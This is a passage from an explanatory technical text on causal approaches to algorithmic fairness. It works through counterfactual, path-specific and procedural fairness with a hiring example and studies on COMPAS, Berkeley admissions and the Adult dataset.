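This last comparison is weaker than it looks. For the ordinary predictors, Kilbertus and colleagues measured how far the predictions were from those of the fair predictor, without switching anyone's race. Part of that distance may reflect the extra information the ordinary predictors use. Their test also allows hidden causes to link grades to test scores but not to race, so it does not cover a dataset in which the background factors themselves differ by race.

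### Who gets into the data

Fawkes and colleagues argue that background factors usually depend on the protected attribute, because the attribute affects who ends up in a dataset. Suppose these factors were independent of sex among law school applicants. Then if the men who applied had been born female, their grades and test scores would have had the same distribution as those of the women who actually applied. All of those men would also still have gone to college, taken the test and applied. They point out that this would have been plainly false in the 1950s, when many women had little access to higher education.

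This distorts the calculation in the hiring example. Suppose U₁ is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and only people with at least five years of experience apply.

- Women have 4 + U₁ years, so those who apply have five or six, with an average of 5.5.
- Men have 6 + U₁ years, so those who apply have between five and eight, with an average of 6.5.

The gap among applicants is one year, although sex makes a difference of two years. An analyst who has only the applicants' records would estimate that the woman would have six years if she were a man, which makes her counterfactual score 92 instead of 99. The analyst underestimates her disadvantage because the women who lost most from it never applied.

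Fawkes and colleagues also derived a test that can rule out independent background factors in some datasets. The test applies to sex, which they treat as roughly random in the general population. Suppose women as a whole are half as likely as men to be in a dataset. Independence then requires each woman to be half as likely to be in it as she would have been as a man. Since no probability exceeds 1, no woman's chance of being in the dataset can exceed one half.

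They applied the test to the Adult dataset, 48,842 records from the 1994 US census that fairness researchers often use. Women make up 33 per cent of the records but 50.9 per cent of the population, so they are 0.475 times as likely as men to be included. But the dataset includes everyone in the census file who met fixed criteria, such as working a positive number of hours. A woman in the file who met them therefore had a probability of 1 of being included, which is above the limit of 0.475. As a result, no model with independent background factors can give correct counterfactuals about sex for these records, whatever causal arrows it contains.

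The test can reject a model but cannot confirm one. In a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers, the limit is 0.421, but it is hard to estimate how likely any particular woman was to be one of those customers. Where the assumption fails, a predictor that is fair according to the model satisfies demographic parity among the people in the data, and Fawkes and colleagues argue that it guarantees nothing more. They left race out of the test because the assumption is even less plausible for race, which is correlated from birth with parents' education, income and neighbourhood.

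### Different answers from the same data

A counterfactual quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions together determine a single value for it. Often they determine only a range, which is called partial identification. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, calculated such ranges for COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. They learned a causal graph from the data, using an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, and then removed arrows that made no sense, such as one from criminal record to race. They sampled 4,000 sets of equations and background distributions that fitted the data, and reported the range covering the middle 95 per cent of the resulting values.

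For sex, the ranges were wide, and the direction of the effect differed between groups. A woman charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two prior offences would have been between 8 and 47 percentage points more likely to get a score above 5 had she been a man. A woman charged with a felony who had more than two prior offences would have been between 2 and 41 points less likely to get one.

The graph contained no causal path from race to the score, so the counterfactual effect of race was exactly zero and COMPAS passed. Yet African-American defendants were 25 points more likely than others to get a score above 5. In the model, hidden common causes of race and the score accounted for the gap, with a range of 23 to 28 points. Rho and colleagues suggest that where a defendant lives might be one of these causes, and argue that such a gap should still count as unfair when an algorithm produces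 the score.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* reaches a very different result with its own classifiers, trained on COMPAS records to predict reoffending without using race. Switching white defendants to African-American changed between 27 and 42 per cent of the "will not reoffend" predictions, depending on the type of classifier. The paper requires race, age and sex to come before the criminal record in the causal order, and its algorithm assumes no hidden common causes. Under those two assumptions, any association between race and a defendant's record must be an effect of race. The two studies examine different predictors, but much of the contrast comes from the assumption about hidden causes.

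There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible causal graphs for ten variables, so nobody can check them all. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* draws repeated random samples from the data, learns graphs from each sample, and runs the fairness test on every learned graph. The paper applies this method to 1,000 simulated people with a protected attribute A and two features, X₁ and X₂. The table shows the share of unfavourable predictions that became favourable when A changed from 0 to 1, for one type of classifier.

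| Assumption about the graph | Average share | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0 to 68% |
| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 60% | 50 to 71% |
| No arrow from A to X₁ | 0.3% | 0 to 5% |

Either assumption narrows the range, but one implies that the classifier is very unfair and the other that it is almost perfectly fair. The range shows how much the answer varies among graphs that satisfy the assumption, so a narrow range is not evidence that the assumption is true.

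### The case for switching everything

Defenders of counterfactual fairness can accept that it combines many effects, because it is meant to remove inherited disadvantage whatever its source. In the loan example from Kusner and colleagues, the lender had no part in the employers' prejudice, but the borrowers couldn't control it either, so the lender should not hold the resulting defaults against them. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument about university admissions, where a university could satisfy demographic parity by admitting only the women who had faced the fewest barriers. Counterfactual fairness would instead adjust for the barriers each woman faced, as far as the causal graph describes them.

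On this view, the woman in the hiring example should get all 30 points. She would have had seven years of experience as a man, and she bears the loss whether earlier employers, her supervisor or the company caused it. This argument is persuasive if all the effects of sex in the model are disadvantages she did not choose, but less so if some reflect her own choices. In the tutoring example, it leads to the wrong decision.

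Counterfactual fairness was also meant to do less than critics sometimes assume. Silva says that he and his colleagues designed it to constrain new predictions and had little interest in using it to diagnose whether an existing outcome is fair. The 30 points are therefore a correction for the company to make, not a measure of how badly it behaved. The 2017 paper already allowed for versions that accept an attribute's influence along some paths. Kilbertus and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, explain that it focused on the total effect to keep the idea accessible. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges another limit, which is that a fair prediction of loan defaults leaves out the effects of past injustice but changes the injustice only indirectly, if at all. The paper therefore turns to choosing policies, such as which New York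 City schools should get money for advanced classes.

Although a causal model can contain errors, Loftus and colleagues argue that a causal approach at least makes the assumptions behind a fairness claim explicit. This is why Fawkes and colleagues could single out one such assumption, the independence of background factors.

Analysts who cannot agree on a causal model can also seek predictions that are fair under several. *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method that computes people's counterfactuals under each of a small number of hand-built models. During training, the method penalises the predictor for giving a person and their counterfactual different predictions under any of the models. The trained predictor is approximately fair under all of them.

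The hiring example shows why the fairness is only approximate. Suppose a second analyst thinks that sex has no effect on experience and that the two-year gap has some other origin. Switching a woman's sex then raises her rating by ten points under this analyst's model and by 20 under the original one. The only linear scores that are exactly fair under both models are those based on

X₂ − 5X₁ + 10A = 50 + U₂

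This is the rating with the effects of both experience and bias removed. The company would have to give up all its information about an applicant's experience except what it can infer from U₂. With a penalty, it can keep some of that information in exchange for a little unfairness under one or both models. The method does not help with a mistake that all the models share, such as fitting them only to people who applied.

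### Flipping one column of the data

A cruder test needs no causal model. The tester changes the entry for sex in a person's record, leaves the other entries alone, and checks whether the prediction changes. In the hiring example, the woman's record would show a man with five years of experience and a rating of 65, who scores 10 + 65 = 75. This test detects the company's six-point deduction but misses the supervisors' bias, which is still in the rating. If the company deleted the term −6A from its formula, the formula would pass even though the ratings were as biased as before. Any program that does not take sex as an input will pass.

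Ceragioli and Primiero note that counterfactual fairness reduces to this test if we ignore the connections between features. It then becomes indistinguishable from individual fairness, which requires similar predictions for similar people. The flip is still a correct test of a narrower question, whether the company would treat the same file differently if it belonged to a man.

Flipping is nevertheless common when developers test software for fairness. Dahal, Lei and colleagues (2026) object in *TabChange* that it can produce records no real person would have. If a tester changes someone's occupation from engineer to nurse, the working hours and income should probably change too. Their program first measures how strongly the attribute is associated with the other columns. If the association is weak, the program only flips the attribute. If it is strong, one neural network compresses the record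 and a second predicts the attribute from the compressed version. The first network is trained to remove information that reveals the attribute, and the program then rebuilds the record with the new value.

Dahal and colleagues compared the program with two other ways of generating records on seven datasets. They counted how often each method produced a record that was both realistic and closer to the original than its competitors' records. The program did best in 8 of 11 tests that changed one attribute and 3 of 4 that changed several. But the method relies on associations, which do not show what causes what. If sex and some other feature have a common cause, the program may change that feature along with sex, whereas a causal switch would leave it unchanged.

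*Simulating counterfactuals* (2023) uses a definition that falls between the flip and the full switch. The definition holds all direct causes of the outcome except the protected attributes at their actual values and lets other features respond. In the paper's recruitment example, changing an applicant's gender may change their first name but not their education, because education directly affects how well they would do the job. This avoids giving an applicant qualifications they do not have. However, if a supervisor's rating also directly affects the outcome, the definition holds that fixed too, along with any bias in it.

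## Switching an attribute along some paths only

Path-specific fairness refines counterfactual fairness by switching the protected attribute along some causal paths and keeping it unchanged along others. In the hiring example, sex has arrows to experience (A → X₁), the supervisor's rating (A → X₂) and the score (A → S). For a female applicant, an analyst who objects to the supervisors' bias and the company's deduction, but not to the experience gap, can set sex to "man" along A → X₂ and A → S and leave it as "woman" along A → X₁. The company then corrects her score for both kinds of bias without crediting her with two years of experience she doesn't have.

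### Nested counterfactuals

Suppose A affects Y both directly and through another variable, M. Y(a, M(a′)) is the value Y would take if A were set to a along the direct path while M had the value it would have had under a′. This is a nested counterfactual, meaning one counterfactual inside another. In the hiring example, if the company responds to "man" while the woman's experience and rating stay as they are, her score is 75, as it was when the tester flipped the entry for sex in her record.

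In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) treat discrimination as a path-specific effect, which is the part of A's effect on Y that travels along chosen paths. To measure it, they take the average outcome when the chosen paths carry a new value of A and all others carry a baseline value, then subtract the average outcome when every path carries the baseline. If the only chosen path is the arrow A → Y, the result is the natural direct effect.

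The table applies this to the woman, with her actual sex as the baseline.

| Arrows that carry "man" | Experience | Rating | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 65 | 69 | |
| A → S | 5 | 65 | 75 | +6 |
| A → X₂ | 5 | 75 | 79 | +10 |
| A → X₁ | 7 | 75 | 83 | +14 |
| All three | 7 | 85 | 99 | +30 |

The three single changes add up to the full 30 points. If only the bias of the company and the supervisors is unfair, the woman should get 69 + 16 = 85. A man with five years of experience and the same U₂ also gets 85, whereas the full switch gave her 14 points more than him.

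### When the parts do not add up

Now suppose the company also takes one point off a woman's score for every year of experience, perhaps because it discounts work done by women. The score becomes

S = 2X₁ + X₂ − 6A − A·X₁

The woman's actual score is 64. As a man she would still score 99, so the full switch is worth 35 points. The single switches give:

- A → S: 10 + 65 = 75, a gain of 11
- A → X₂: 10 + 75 − 6 − 5 = 74, a gain of 10
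- A → X₁: 14 + 75 − 6 − 7 = 76, a gain of 12

These add up to 33. The missing two points come from the product A·X₁. Switching A → S alone removes the discount on the five years she has. Switching A → X₁ alone gives her two more years, but the company discounts those too, which lowers her score by two points. She recovers these two points only if both arrows switch. If A → S switches first, the extra years are worth 14 points instead of 12. If A → X₁ switches first, removing the company's bias is worth 13 points instead of 11. The order is arbitrary, so there is no reason to attribute the two points to one arrow rather than the other.

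Nabi and Shpitser measure the indirect effect after making the direct switch, so their two effects always add up to the total, here 11 + 24 = 35. Rho and colleagues measure both effects from the same baseline, which gives 11 + 22 = 33. A company measuring how much of a gap is direct discrimination can therefore get different answers from the same equations.

The product also makes the correction vary from person to person. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) shows that in a linear model, the correction for one person equals the path-specific effect for the whole population. In the original hiring model, every woman gets the same six points to correct for the company's direct bias. With the discount, a woman gets 6 + X₁ points, which is 11 if she has five years of experience and 16 if she has ten.

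### Which paths count as fair

The Berkeley admissions data illustrate the effect of this choice. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, report that Berkeley admitted 45.5 per cent of the men and 30.4 per cent of the women among 4,526 applicants. They attribute the whole gap to women applying to departments with lower admission rates, which makes the direct effect of sex on admission zero and the effect through department 15.1 percentage points. Berkeley therefore passes if the path through department is considered fair; otherwise, the whole gap counts as unfair.

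Chiappa and Gillam consider the department path fair. Someone who suspects that hostile departments deter women might want to count only part of that path as unfair. They can't do this with the current graph, because a single arrow from sex to department covers both hostility and personal interest. They would have to add a variable for each department's reputation and find data on it.

Nabi and Shpitser leave such judgements to people who know the field. They think an employer may use a physical fitness test to hire construction workers but not accountants, even if sex affects the result in both cases. In their construction example, sex also affects how many children an applicant has. They object to sex influencing hiring through the number of children, but accept its influence through a strength test.

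### Resolving variables and proxies

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) labels variables, which is less tedious than judging every path separately. A resolving variable, such as department choice, is one that the protected attribute influences in a way the analyst accepts. A predictor shows unresolved discrimination if a causal path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable.

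A proxy is a descendant of the protected attribute that should not affect the prediction, such as a person's name. A predictor is free of proxy discrimination if the distribution of its predictions stays the same whatever value the proxy is set to. Analysts who use this criterion accept every path that does not run through a proxy, whereas those who look for resolving variables treat every path as suspect until they find a justification for it. Using proxies also makes the intervention easier to define, since it is clearer what it means to change someone's name than their race.

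Both methods work by restricting the predictor's weights. Suppose experience is a resolving variable in the hiring example, and the company scores applicants with

w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + w₃A

The rating contains −10A, so the bias cancels if w₃ = 10w₂. With the company's own weights on experience and rating, the score becomes 2X₁ + X₂ + 10A, which gives the woman 85 points. The company needs to know her sex to do this. If it is not allowed to use it, it has to ignore the rating (w₂ = 0), including the five points that supervisors fairly add for each year of experience.

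Proxies can be handled similarly. If a feature X equals αA + βZ + noise, where Z is the proxy, a predictor based on X − βZ is free of proxy discrimination. It still depends on A through α, which this approach permits. The analyst has to know the causal effect β, which a regression of X on Z alone generally estimates incorrectly because A influences both X and Z.

Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that no test based only on the recorded data can always detect unresolved discrimination. They compare two models that produce the same data. In the first, the attribute A influences X₁, which alone determines the chance of a good outcome, so the best predictor is X₁. In the second, A influences the outcome directly and the outcome influences X₂. The best predictor is then A + X₂, which equals X₁ in every record. If X₁ is a resolving variable, the predictor shows unresolved discrimination only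 in the second model.

### Constraining the model

Leaving the attribute out of the inputs removes its direct effect on the prediction, as *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) notes, but not its effects through other inputs. Nabi and Shpitser's method can remove both kinds of effect by changing the statistical model that produces the predictions.

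1. Choose the unfair paths and find a formula that estimates the effect along them from the data.
2. Fit the model as closely as possible to the data, but require the estimated effect to lie between two limits near zero.
3. Make predictions from this constrained model, which describes a "fair world" close to the actual one.

The third step is complicated because new applicants come from the actual world, whose biases have shaped their records. Nabi and Shpitser ignore each person's own values for the variables the constraint affects, and average over the values those variables might have in the fair world. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) calls this mapping of new applicants a key difficulty. If a company averaged over ratings in this way, two women with the same experience would get the same score even if one did much better work.

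Nabi and Shpitser tried the method on COMPAS records of Black and white defendants in Florida. They treated the effect of race through prior convictions as fair and its direct effect on predicted reoffending as unfair. In an ordinary model, switching a defendant from white to Black along the direct path multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. They then required this figure to lie between 0.95 and 1.05, where 1 means no effect. This lowered accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 per cent, whereas removing race from the model lowered it to 64.0 per cent.

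They also estimated the direct effect of race on COMPAS scores. Being Black instead of white multiplied the odds of a high-risk score by 2.1, and they concluded that the tool was severely discriminatory. But their data lacked some of the information that COMPAS uses, so the figure may include effects of race that run through the missing information. The estimate also depends on the graph, since Rho and colleagues found no causal path from race to the score.

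The same method can increase an effect. Nabi and Shpitser suggest that a university could implement affirmative action by setting a minimum for the effect of race on admission along paths it approves of, such as the one through academic merit.

### Correcting the record

Chiappa and Gillam object that such constraints distort the model of how the data arose and that averaging throws away useful information about the person. They change the person's record instead. The calculation below does this for the woman in the hiring example, with A → X₂ and A → S as the unfair arrows.

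1. Infer her background factors from her actual record, which gives U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 0.
2. Keep her five years of experience, since the arrow to experience is fair.
3. Recompute her rating without the supervisors' bias: 50 + 25 + 0 = 75.
4. Compute her score from the corrected rating, without the company's deduction: 10 + 75 = 85.

A woman with the same experience but a U₂ of 10 would get 95, so the method preserves the difference in their work. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) states the general rule. The predictor uses a variable unchanged if it is not a descendant of the attribute, or if the attribute influences it only fairly. It uses a corrected version of every descendant that the attribute influences unfairly.

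To test their method, Chiappa and Gillam altered the Berkeley data so that admissions directly favoured men. A predictor that used both department and sex was 71.6 per cent accurate, and one that used only the department path was 67.9 per cent accurate. Their method removed the added bias and was 67.1 per cent accurate, only slightly below the department-only predictor. The test favoured their method because they knew which bias to remove.

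The correction relies on accurate equations. If the true effect of sex on ratings varies with age and the model leaves this out, the difference ends up in the estimated U₂, which then depends on sex, and the corrected rating would still carry some bias. Chiappa and Gillam therefore add a penalty during training that pushes the estimated background factors towards the same distribution for women and men. On a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, their corrected and uncorrected predictions were both 76 per cent accurate at the end of training.

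### Nodes, edges and paths

*Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) distinguishes three kinds of intervention by how finely they divide a variable's influence.

- A **node intervention** sends one value of a variable to all its descendants. Counterfactual fairness uses this kind, the variable-level intervention.
- An **edge intervention** can send a different value along each arrow that leaves the variable.
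- A **path intervention** can send a different value along each complete path, even when two paths begin with the same arrow.

Every node intervention is also an edge intervention, and every edge intervention is also a path intervention.

In the hiring example, A → X₁ → S and A → X₁ → X₂ → S share their first arrow. Suppose the company may count years of experience in the score, but supervisors should not have added points for them in their ratings. To measure the unfair effect, an analyst would switch sex along A → X₁ → X₂ → S only. The analyst would use seven years of experience in the rating equation and five in the score equation. The rating would then be 75, and the score would rise by ten points to 79. The path A → X₁ → S accounts for the other four of the 14 points.

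### When the data cannot separate the paths

An analyst who knows the equations can compute any of these numbers, but one who has only data and a graph needs stronger assumptions when an intervention divides a variable's influence more finely. If the graph is right and has no hidden common causes, the data determine the average result of any node intervention, and a randomised experiment could in principle check the assumptions behind that result.

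Edge interventions that send conflicting values need an assumption that no experiment can check. For a direct effect, the outcome a person would have under a, with M held at some value, must be statistically independent of the value M would have had under a′. Nobody can observe the same person under both. If the assumption holds and there are no other variables to adjust for, the natural direct effect is

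Σₘ (E[Y | a, m] − E[Y | a′, m]) P(m | a′)

The formula weights the gap between the groups at each value of M by how common that value is in the baseline group, then sums the results. At Berkeley, M is the department. If there is no gap within any department, every term is zero, and so is the direct effect.

For path interventions, even this assumption is not enough. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove that the data determine the result only if all paths beginning with the same arrow carry the same value, in which case the path intervention is an edge intervention. Switching only A → X₁ → X₂ → S violates this condition. The result then depends on how each woman's experience relates to the experience she would have had as a man, and no record contains both. Researchers call X₁ a recanting witness, because it would have to pass one value to the rating and another to the score. The problem arises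 even without hidden common causes, but not in linear models with independent, normally distributed errors, where the assumptions are strong enough to fill in the missing value.

Hidden common causes can make simpler effects unidentifiable too. Nabi and Shpitser recommend measuring the hidden variable if possible. Otherwise, an analyst could constrain a larger set of paths whose combined effect is identifiable, provided the effects along those paths all have the same sign and so can't cancel out. The remaining option is to calculate a range of possible values for the effect, which Rho and colleagues' method can do for nested counterfactuals. Nabi and Shpitser reject an earlier proposal to delete arrows from the graph until the effect becomes identifiable, calling this "redefining success". They are right, because showing that a predictor is fair in a graph known to be false doesn't assure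 applicants that it will treat them fairly.

### Splitting the attribute

We can make sense of someone being a man for one purpose and a woman for another by splitting the attribute into parts that each act on one descendant. Nabi and Shpitser illustrate this with smoking, which consists of exposure to smoke and exposure to nicotine. Suppose that smoke causes lung cancer, while nicotine affects health only in other ways. A nicotine patch gives someone a smoker's exposure to nicotine and a non-smoker's exposure to smoke.

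The graph replaces the single variable for smoking with separate variables for smoke and nicotine. These always have the same value in ordinary smokers and non-smokers, but the patch sets them to different values. An edge intervention on smoking then becomes a node intervention on one of its parts. This also makes the untestable assumption less worrying, because researchers could vary smoke and nicotine separately in an experiment.

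Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen advise using edge interventions only where one can at least conceive of changing the relevant part alone. In the hiring example, this is easiest for A → S. Researchers have sent employers CVs that were identical except for the name, which changes what the employer believes about the applicant. For A → X₂, one could imagine supervisors rating work without knowing who did it. It is much less clear which part of being a woman reduces an applicant's experience, or how anyone could change that part alone. Splitting sex into parts also doesn't help with the recanting witness, because both problematic paths start with the same arrow out of sex.

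### The cost of causal fairness

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) simulated a college that has to satisfy these definitions when it admits students. The 100,000 applicants come from two racial groups, one of which has fewer educational opportunities. Opportunities affect both preparation and test scores, and preparation also affects test scores. The college sees only race and test score, and can admit a fixed share of applicants.

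They allowed race to affect admission through preparation, but not along the path from race to opportunities to test score to admission, which might reflect access to test coaching. The best policy under this requirement was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance, and counterfactual fairness led to the same lottery. Other policies would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

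A small example shows why. Suppose test scores are either high or low, and any applicant might have had either score if their race had been different. Fairness requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance they would have had as a member of the other group. Some applicants have the highest chance, say high scorers in group 0. Their chance is an average of the chances of high and low scorers in group 1, and an average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone in group 1 has the highest chance too. Low scorers in group 0 must have it as well, since their chance is another average over group 1, and so everyone has the same chance.

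This argument fails if the switch changes every score by the same amount. If everyone would score 30 points higher in the other group, the college can set cut-offs 30 points apart and satisfy the definition. The original hiring model and the additive model that Kusner and colleagues used for law school grades both have uniform effects like this. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such effects are rare in practice. The lottery result also does not apply to versions of path-specific fairness that compare average decisions for broader groups instead of for people with identical records.

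In Silva's test-score example, a fair policy can still select on merit if a person's scores as a woman and as a man are perfectly correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, a fair policy based only on sex and score has to be a lottery. A college can't determine from any data which case it is in. It also couldn't estimate the effect along the path in the simulation without further assumptions, because opportunities are a recanting witness, meaning they would have to take one value for the test score and another for preparation.

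Nilforoshan and colleagues' more general theorem covers policies other than lotteries. For almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies path-specific or counterfactual fairness has a feasible alternative that every decision-maker in a certain class prefers. These decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank them within each racial group, but may differ in how much they value diversity. The theorem also requires that the benefit of admitting an applicant varies continuously and that the fairness test compares only finitely many categories of applicant.

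Blocking causal paths can also reduce accuracy. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) divides the accuracy lost by a fair predictor among the paths it blocks, and compares each loss with the gain in fairness. In several real datasets, gains in fairness almost always came with losses in accuracy. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) still uses Nabi and Shpitser's definition of an unfair effect and looks for predictors that satisfy constraints on that effect.

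A defender of path-specific fairness can reply that the class of decision-makers leaves out anyone who thinks it wrong in itself to reject an applicant because of a biased test. Such a person might accept a policy that produces fewer graduates to avoid that wrong. This reply is more convincing for a modest correction, such as adding 16 points to a woman's score, than for a lottery that ignores everything an applicant has done. Nilforoshan and colleagues would have colleges choose the policy with the best expected consequences, counting diversity as one of them. This still requires causal knowledge, but of the effects of admitting someone rather than the effects of their race.

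## Changing a local mechanism instead of a variable

Path-specific fairness limits the causal paths through which a changed attribute can affect the result, but the analyst still asks how the result would have differed if the person's sex or race had been different. In *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (2023), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, Tang, Wang and colleagues start instead from the process that produced the result. They separate two counterfactual questions: what the prediction would have been if certain variables had taken other values, and what it would have been "had certain local causal mechanisms behaved differently". They argue that earlier work on causal fairness asked only about variables, and that a fair process requires asking about mechanisms.

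In the hiring example, changing a variable means asking what the woman would have scored as a man, and the answer is 99. Changing a mechanism means asking what she would have scored if supervisors did not mark women down. In that case she is still a woman with five years of experience, and only the equation for ratings changes.

The arrow is the smallest unit that Tang and colleagues judge. They call it objectionable if it carries discrimination and neutral otherwise. A variable, its direct causes and the mechanism linking them form a local causal module. In the hiring example, the module for the rating contains experience, sex and the way supervisors turn them into points.

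The emphasis on process comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. When one person cuts a cake and takes the last piece, we know beforehand what a fair division is, and the procedure reliably produces it. A criminal trial also has a standard of success independent of the procedure, but sometimes fails to meet it. What Rawls called pure procedural justice has no such standard, so an outcome is just only because people actually followed a fair procedure. Tang and colleagues think predictions about people belong in this last category, because researchers have proposed many incompatible definitions of a fair outcome and the public is also divided over them.

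### Disguised procedural unfairness

Many methods for causal fairness train a predictor under a constraint that keeps unfair effects at or near zero. Tang and colleagues show that this can also change the parts of the process that nobody objected to. Their example has five variables: a protected attribute A, an unrelated characteristic C, two intermediate variables M and L, and an outcome Y. Leaving out the constants, the equations are:

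M = m₁A + m₂C + noise

L = l₁A + l₂C + l₃M + noise

Y = y₁A + y₂C + y₃M + y₄L + noise

The unfair paths are the direct one from A to Y and those that go through M, so the unfair effect is

y₁ + m₁(y₃ + y₄l₃)

Researchers have proposed different ways to remove it. Kilbertus and colleagues require y₁ = 0 and y₃ + y₄l₃ = 0, which many sets of coefficients satisfy. Nabi and Shpitser require the whole expression to be close to zero, and setting y₁ and m₁ to zero is one way to achieve this. Tang and colleagues fitted two solutions of the first kind and one of the second to simulated data, for which they knew the true coefficients. In all three, y₂ moved away from its true value by a different amount, even though it describes the arrow from C to Y, which is neutral and does not involve A.

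They call such unintended changes disguised procedural unfairness. The term also covers choosing reference points in a way that fails to give the least advantaged people the greatest benefit. A neutral influence may stop being neutral once training has strengthened or weakened it. None of the three changes is obviously preferable to the others.

The hiring example shows how the changes come about. Suppose half the applicants are women, and U₁ and U₂ have variances of 1 and 25. The company uses least squares to train a linear predictor of its own past scores. The table shows the predictor's weights under several requirements, and how much higher the average prediction is for men than for women.

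| Requirement | Experience | Rating | Sex | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | −6 | 30 |
| No weight on sex | 2 | 1.2 | 0 | 28 |
| No effect of the supervisors' or company's bias, sex available | 6 | 1 | 10 | 22 |
| No effect of the supervisors' or company's bias, sex unavailable | 11 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| None in training, both biases removed afterwards | 2 | 1 | 10 | 14 |

If the company puts no weight on sex, the rating partly substitutes for it, because women have lower ratings. The weight on the rating rises from 1 to 1.2, and the gap falls by only two points instead of the six that the company used to deduct. If the company must also remove the supervisors' bias, and can use sex to do so, the weight on experience triples. Women have less experience on average, so this restores half of the 16-point penalty that the requirement was meant to remove.

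Both predictors that remove the supervisors' bias pass a path-specific test that treats the experience gap as fair, since the test doesn't limit how heavily experience may count. They also hurt men with little experience. Each extra year of experience adds 11 points to a person's prediction under either predictor, compared with seven under the original process.

A weight of 6 gives the smallest error among predictors that meet the requirement and can use sex. But the company is predicting its own biased scores, so part of that accuracy comes from reproducing the bias. This weakens a defense that could be made of constrained training, that the weights are there to make accurate predictions, not to describe how anyone should value experience. The defense would be stronger if the company were predicting something that bias had not affected.

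According to Tang and colleagues, the changes violate Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, under which people with the same ability and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their arbitrary circumstances. This stretches the principle, because Rawls had in mind circumstances such as the social class someone is born into, not an optimiser's choice of coefficients. But even without Rawls's principle, a company that has decided that two points per year of experience is fair has good reason to object when its fairness software changes this to six.

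Tang and colleagues also suggest repairing the older methods by constraining the neutral paths too, keeping their effects close to what they would be without any fairness requirement. This would require listing every path and checking that the data can determine the effect along each one, which is difficult in a large graph.

*Masking Causality and Conditional Dependence* (2026) describes a related problem with rules that limit only an average effect. Optimising under such a rule almost always leads to unfair treatment within subgroups, which the average hides. Someone who sees only the decisions may take a long time to notice the unfairness, especially if the records contain many features.

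### Changing what an arrow carries

One way to avoid disguised procedural unfairness is to train without any fairness constraint and then delete the objectionable terms. In the hiring example, deleting −10A from the rating equation and −6A from the score equation leaves the other terms unchanged. Tang and colleagues reject this as a general solution because it depends on the equations being sums of separate terms. In a neural network, many parameters act on several inputs at once, and there is no principled way to find the ones that belong to a single arrow.

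They therefore leave the parameters alone and change the inputs. For everyone, they replace the actual value on an objectionable arrow with a fixed value, called a reference point. This works for any function. For example, if the company also deducted a point from women for each year of experience, feeding 0 into the score equation in place of A would remove both that deduction and the fixed one.

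The procedure consists of two algorithms, one inside the other. The outer algorithm trains the modules and puts them together:

1. Take the causal graph, with its objectionable arrows marked, and sort the variables so that causes come before effects.
2. For each variable that has direct causes, fit a model that predicts it from them, with no fairness constraint. Tang and colleagues use a small neural network for each module.
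3. Go through the modules in order, applying the inner algorithm to each, until the last one gives the prediction.

The inner algorithm deals with one module at a time:

1. If the analyst knows how the mechanism should behave, replace the fitted model with the correct one.
2. Otherwise, look at each input. If its arrow is objectionable, use the reference point.
3. If its arrow is neutral but the input lies downstream of a change already made, use the recomputed value.
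4. In all other cases, use the value in the person's record.

Within a module, each direct cause has only one arrow to the output, so each input is either objectionable or neutral. The same variable can be objectionable in one module and neutral in another. In the paper's worked example, A and C are the starting variables, V₁ to V₄ are intermediate variables, and Y is the outcome. The objectionable arrows are A → V₂, V₁ → V₄, A → Y, V₁ → Y and V₂ → Y. V₁ keeps its recorded value, and the table shows the inputs to the other modules.

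| Output | Inputs set to reference points | Recomputed inputs | Recorded inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V₂ | A | none | C, V₁ |
| V₃ | none | V₂ | C |
| V₄ | V₁ | V₂ | none |
| Y | A, V₁, V₂ | V₃, V₄ | none |

The person's actual V₁ helps determine V₂, but a fixed value replaces V₁ on the arrows to V₄ and Y. The module for V₃ contains no objectionable arrow, but its output must change because V₂ has changed.

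The table also shows that the prediction uses only the recorded values of C and V₁, which is a weakness. Two people who share those values get the same prediction, however much their records differ on V₂, V₃ and V₄. The worked example recomputes each variable from its causes alone and drops the person's background term, so it loses personal detail much as Nabi and Shpitser's averaging does. Chiappa and Gillam's method avoids this by adding each person's background term back, and the calculations below do the same.

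Suppose that the arrows A → X₂ and A → S are objectionable in the hiring example. Setting A to 0 in those two arrows only raises the woman's rating from 65 to 75 and her score from 69 to 85. Switching A to 0 everywhere would raise her score to 99. Men's scores do not change, since A is already 0 for them.

Because each module is trained separately, a company that changes its mind about which arrows are objectionable only needs to rerun the prediction step, without retraining any module. Tang and colleagues tested such a system on random graphs with 1,024 variables. It needed about 7.6 million parameters, slightly fewer than the ordinary neural network they compared it with.

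### A fault that does not start at the protected attribute

The hiring example has so far assumed that supervisors are right to add five points for each year of experience. Suppose instead that a year of experience improves someone's work by only three points' worth, and the other two points reward people just for having been around longer. The defensible rating equation is then

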